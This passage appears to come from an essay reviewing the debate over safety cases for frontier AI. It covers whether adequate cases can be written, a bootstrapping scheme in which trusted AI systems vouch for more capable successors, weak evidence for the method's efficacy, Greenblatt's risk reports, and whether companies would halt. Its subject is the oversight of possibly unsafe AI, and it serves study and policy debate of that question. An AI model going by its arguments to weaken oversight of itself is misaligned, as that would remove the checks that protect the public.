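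Seth Herd, another commenter, accepted that it may be extremely difficult to write an adequate safety case for very capable agents, but saw this as an advantage. He argued that companies could easily write safety cases for the models of the time, such as GPT-4. Once this had become normal, they would have to wait for real progress in alignment before they could write one for a much more dangerous system. Shlegeris thought companies could not be made to wait, because they and their governments would not coordinate well enough. The two disagree mainly about politics, since neither disputes that the safety case would be inadequate.

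Clymer is more optimistic, and thinks developers could become more than 90% confident that a superintelligent system is safe. They would start with an AI system they trust, let it develop and vouch for a slightly more capable one, and repeat the process. If each of ten handovers had a 99% chance of preserving safety, all ten would succeed about 90% of the time. But the remaining 10% risk is a million times the yearly limit of one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, so even 90% confidence would fall far short of the safety standards of other industries.

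### Little evidence that safety cases improve decisions

Neither side has much data. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is "little empirical evidence for the efficacy of safety cases", although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Their approval is weak evidence, because someone whose system never had an accident can't easily tell whether the safety case prevented one. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that most other safety activities haven't been shown to work or to be worth their cost either.

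Accident records are unlikely to settle the question. Suppose an industry would average two major accidents in 20 years without safety cases and one with them. The chance of at most one accident in that time would be about 41% without safety cases and 74% with them, so a good record would be only weak evidence that they helped.

Evidence is similarly lacking for methods that put a number on how much confidence a safety case deserves. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found that people who propose such methods usually offer an example with a plausible result, but seldom test the method in a controlled experiment or against past cases.

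The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case suggests that safety cases can both reveal uncertainty and hide it. The reviewers could raise so many specific doubts because Google had written out its argument. But Google had expressed more confidence than its evidence supported.

An experiment on reviewers would be quicker than waiting for accidents. Researchers could take past systems with known faults and give one group of reviewers a full safety case, and another group the same evidence without the argument. They could then count the faults each group found and ask how confident the reviewers were. The results would support AISI if the first group found more faults, and Leveson if its members were more confident where they had missed faults, and they could easily support both.

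### Who has to prove what, and who can refuse

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt proposes making risk reports the main document instead of safety cases. A risk report would collect the strongest evidence for and against danger, including incidents, interviews with staff and risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. Outside experts would check it and comment on what the company had removed before publication. It would not have to conclude how large the risk is. Greenblatt thinks that writing a safety case has "bad epistemic effects", especially because the company probably wouldn't stop if the case failed.

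A reader on Redwood Research's blog doubted that a new name would change what researchers write. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly support this doubt, since Anthropic argues in them for a low rating much as it would in a safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risk throughout development. Clymer is a leading author on safety cases but prefers risk reports for now because they take less work and are easier to win political support for.

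The choice between a safety case and a risk report matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose the company with the coding model has never tested whether tired engineers catch faults. In a safety case, the claim that they do would have no support, and the company should not go ahead. A risk report would list the same gap as an open question, which a hurried manager could take to mean that nobody had found a problem. Greenblatt acknowledges this objection to risk reports, and also that companies can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof, but expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones and doubts that exposing a bad one would provoke strong action. A sensible compromise, which Greenblatt also suggests, is to include a safety case in the risk report and have outsiders criticise it.

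Fixed rules would leave less room for persuasion than safety cases. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* reports Leveson's view that people are more likely to wrongly conclude that a system is safe when they judge an argument than when they check that the developer has taken specific precautions. Buhl and colleagues agree that rules are easier to check, but warn that they go out of date and give developers no reason to exceed them. In reply to Shlegeris, Richard Ngo raised the concern that if the law defines an adequate safety case as whatever satisfies the regulator, politicians can press the regulator to be satisfied. Buhl and colleagues suggest using rules for the best-understood risks and safety cases for the most advanced models, and turning good practice into rules as models advance.

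All of these arrangements depend on someone being able to refuse. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes a process for AISI in which a red team can reject a safety case before it reaches the decision-maker, who can also reject it. The paper also admits that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI, so a strict reviewer would have to refuse often. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists dependence on the regulator's culture among the standard criticisms of the method. Nuclear regulators can withhold a licence, whereas eight of the twelve AI companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 25% or less for their commitments to halt development when safeguards are inadequate.

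In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt estimates that if companies build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, there is less than a 20% chance that they will produce safety cases that justify high confidence. Greenblatt also thinks no company is likely to hold back voluntarily because it lacks one. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic can change its current policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. A company's promise to write safety cases would have the same weakness if the company could withdraw it.
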